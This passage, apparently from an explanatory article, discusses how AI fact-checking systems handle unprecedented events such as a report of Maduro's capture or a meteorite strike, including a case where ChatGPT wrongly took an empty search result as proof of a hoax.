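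The system was slightly more accurate than the best competing method on both test collections, by 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points. These gains come from the whole system, which also chooses video frames in a new way, so they do not show how much the separation helped. Separation also does not remove the problem for unprecedented events. The model that examines the video does no searching, so it relies largely on its training data to detect factual errors, and genuine footage of Maduro's capture would have contradicted that data. The combining network learns how much weight to give each verdict from past examples, few of which are likely to resemble such an event.

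The meteorite report would be even harder to handle in its first few minutes. A monitor might flag it and start a search, but the search would find nothing if no other agency had published the story yet. A chatbot that took the empty result as proof of a hoax would repeat ChatGPT's mistake, even though the monitor and the search had both worked. It would do better to say that one agency has reported the strike and nobody else has confirmed it yet.
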